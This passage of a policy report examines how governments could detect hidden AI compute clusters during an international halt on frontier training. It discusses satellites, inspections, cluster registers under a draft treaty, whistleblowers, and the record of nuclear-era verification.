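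Some of these tools can search a whole country, while others can only check a suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellites as a first filter for large sites, partly because a government can use them without permission. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten call them "a confirmation tool, not a search tool". The same is largely true of inspectors, who can establish within minutes whether a hall contains servers but need to know which hall to visit. During a halt, even excellent inspectors could have few sites to check.

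Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they contain less on finding hidden compute than on controlling known sites. Six include satellite surveillance, five include protection for whistleblowers, and two contain no measure for finding hidden sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a more recent catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms, gives the problem more weight, with the detection of covert projects as one of its four categories.

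### A register of every cluster above 16 H100e

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to turn these tools into a procedure. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

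Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of the location, type and number of chips in every such group, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Countries could demand challenge inspections of sites they suspect, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the draft's limit, when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered them, and which methods they rate as very useful to foreign verifiers. They rate mandatory reporting and chip sales records as very useful at every cluster size.

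| Cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by | Other methods rated very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same, plus black market monitoring |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Inspections, whistleblowers, black market monitoring |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, whistleblowers, black market monitoring |
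| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Whistleblowers, black market monitoring |

These times assume that chips run at half their 8-bit peak. At the slower rate used above, 35 percent of FP16 peak, 100,000 H100e would take about eight hours.

For most sizes, authorities would register a cluster at about the time it could first break the limit, but the largest clusters could break it within hours. A country under suspicion would have five days to explain itself, and in that time a cluster of 100,000 H100e could perform more than 40 times the permitted number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e before any treaty takes effect.

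The draft's text requires a complete register within 120 days, but its timetable allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters, those of 16 to 100 H100e. The longer period seems more realistic. Satellites and power monitoring are very useful only at 10,000 H100e and above, more than 600 times the legal threshold, so finding small clusters depends on paperwork and informants.

The high rating for whistleblowers also depends on why governments agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign such a treaty only if fear of AI is widespread, and people who share that fear would be more willing to report a secret project. If governments agreed to a halt for other reasons, such as a temporary diplomatic bargain, fewer insiders might come forward.

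### How well have governments counted?

American officials' estimates of Chinese compute have a mixed record so far, with one far below the leading independent estimate, from Epoch AI, and another reportedly far above it. The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's 2025 output was a quarter of Epoch AI's. If both counted the same chips, the difference is nearly four times the hidden cluster described above. SemiAnalysis's estimate of restricted Nvidia hardware in China is roughly twice Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips, and SemiAnalysis claims that the department agrees with the higher figure.

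Classified estimates may be better. The CIA's work on the Urals grid is evidence that intelligence agencies can accurately measure a site they already suspect, but not that they can find every site.

China's government would also struggle to complete an honest declaration, since its national platform leaves about a million H100e unmonitored. Some owners of those chips presumably report to other authorities, but others, especially those with smuggled chips, may have told nobody. Foreign inspectors who found an undeclared cluster would have to decide whether Beijing had hidden it or hadn't known about it.

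### Would all of this be enough?

Harack and colleagues (2025) give the most optimistic answer in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, they conclude that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances. They think governments could, with serious effort, verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years. Scher and colleagues likewise believe their draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now.

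The record of nuclear arms control gives this view some support. Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems for treaties such as START, which limited American and Soviet missiles and bombers, or in the international network that detects nuclear tests. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and these systems detected all of them.

Methods that are unreliable alone can be effective together, as Wasil and colleagues argue. If four independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the chance that at least one found it would be 87 percent.

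That calculation fails if one circumstance defeats several methods at once. A small site gives off little heat, uses little electricity and has few employees, so satellites, grid data and whistleblowers are all less likely to reveal it. Deliberate concealment makes detection even less likely. If the four methods always succeeded or failed together, using all four would be no better than using one.

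The closest nuclear precedent for a hidden data center is an undeclared nuclear facility. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them, once concentrated its inspections on declared facilities, especially before the 1990s. Baker found that these inspections repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programs involved all ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. Building a bomb in secret takes a long time, so other countries had years to discover these programs. They would have less time to find a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

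Scher and Thiergart doubt that searches for secret data centers could contribute much to a verification system, except perhaps for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. They prefer to track chips from the factory, which works well for future production, but existing chips would have to be accounted for through declarations and intelligence.

They also suggest that verification should count as successful if it makes cheating vastly harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, has about 1.2 million H100e. To make a secret training run take 100 times as long as it would on Colossus 2, governments would have to be confident that the project had no more than about 12,000 H100e. That is close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become unreliable even when nobody is hiding the site.

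The optimistic view is plausible if governments have several years to prepare. They could put new chips under control at the factory, inspect the large sites and gradually trace the rest. But an emergency halt would have to start with whatever list existed that day. If countries then took the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for the first registers, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e could complete two-thirds of a Grok 4-sized training run in that time.
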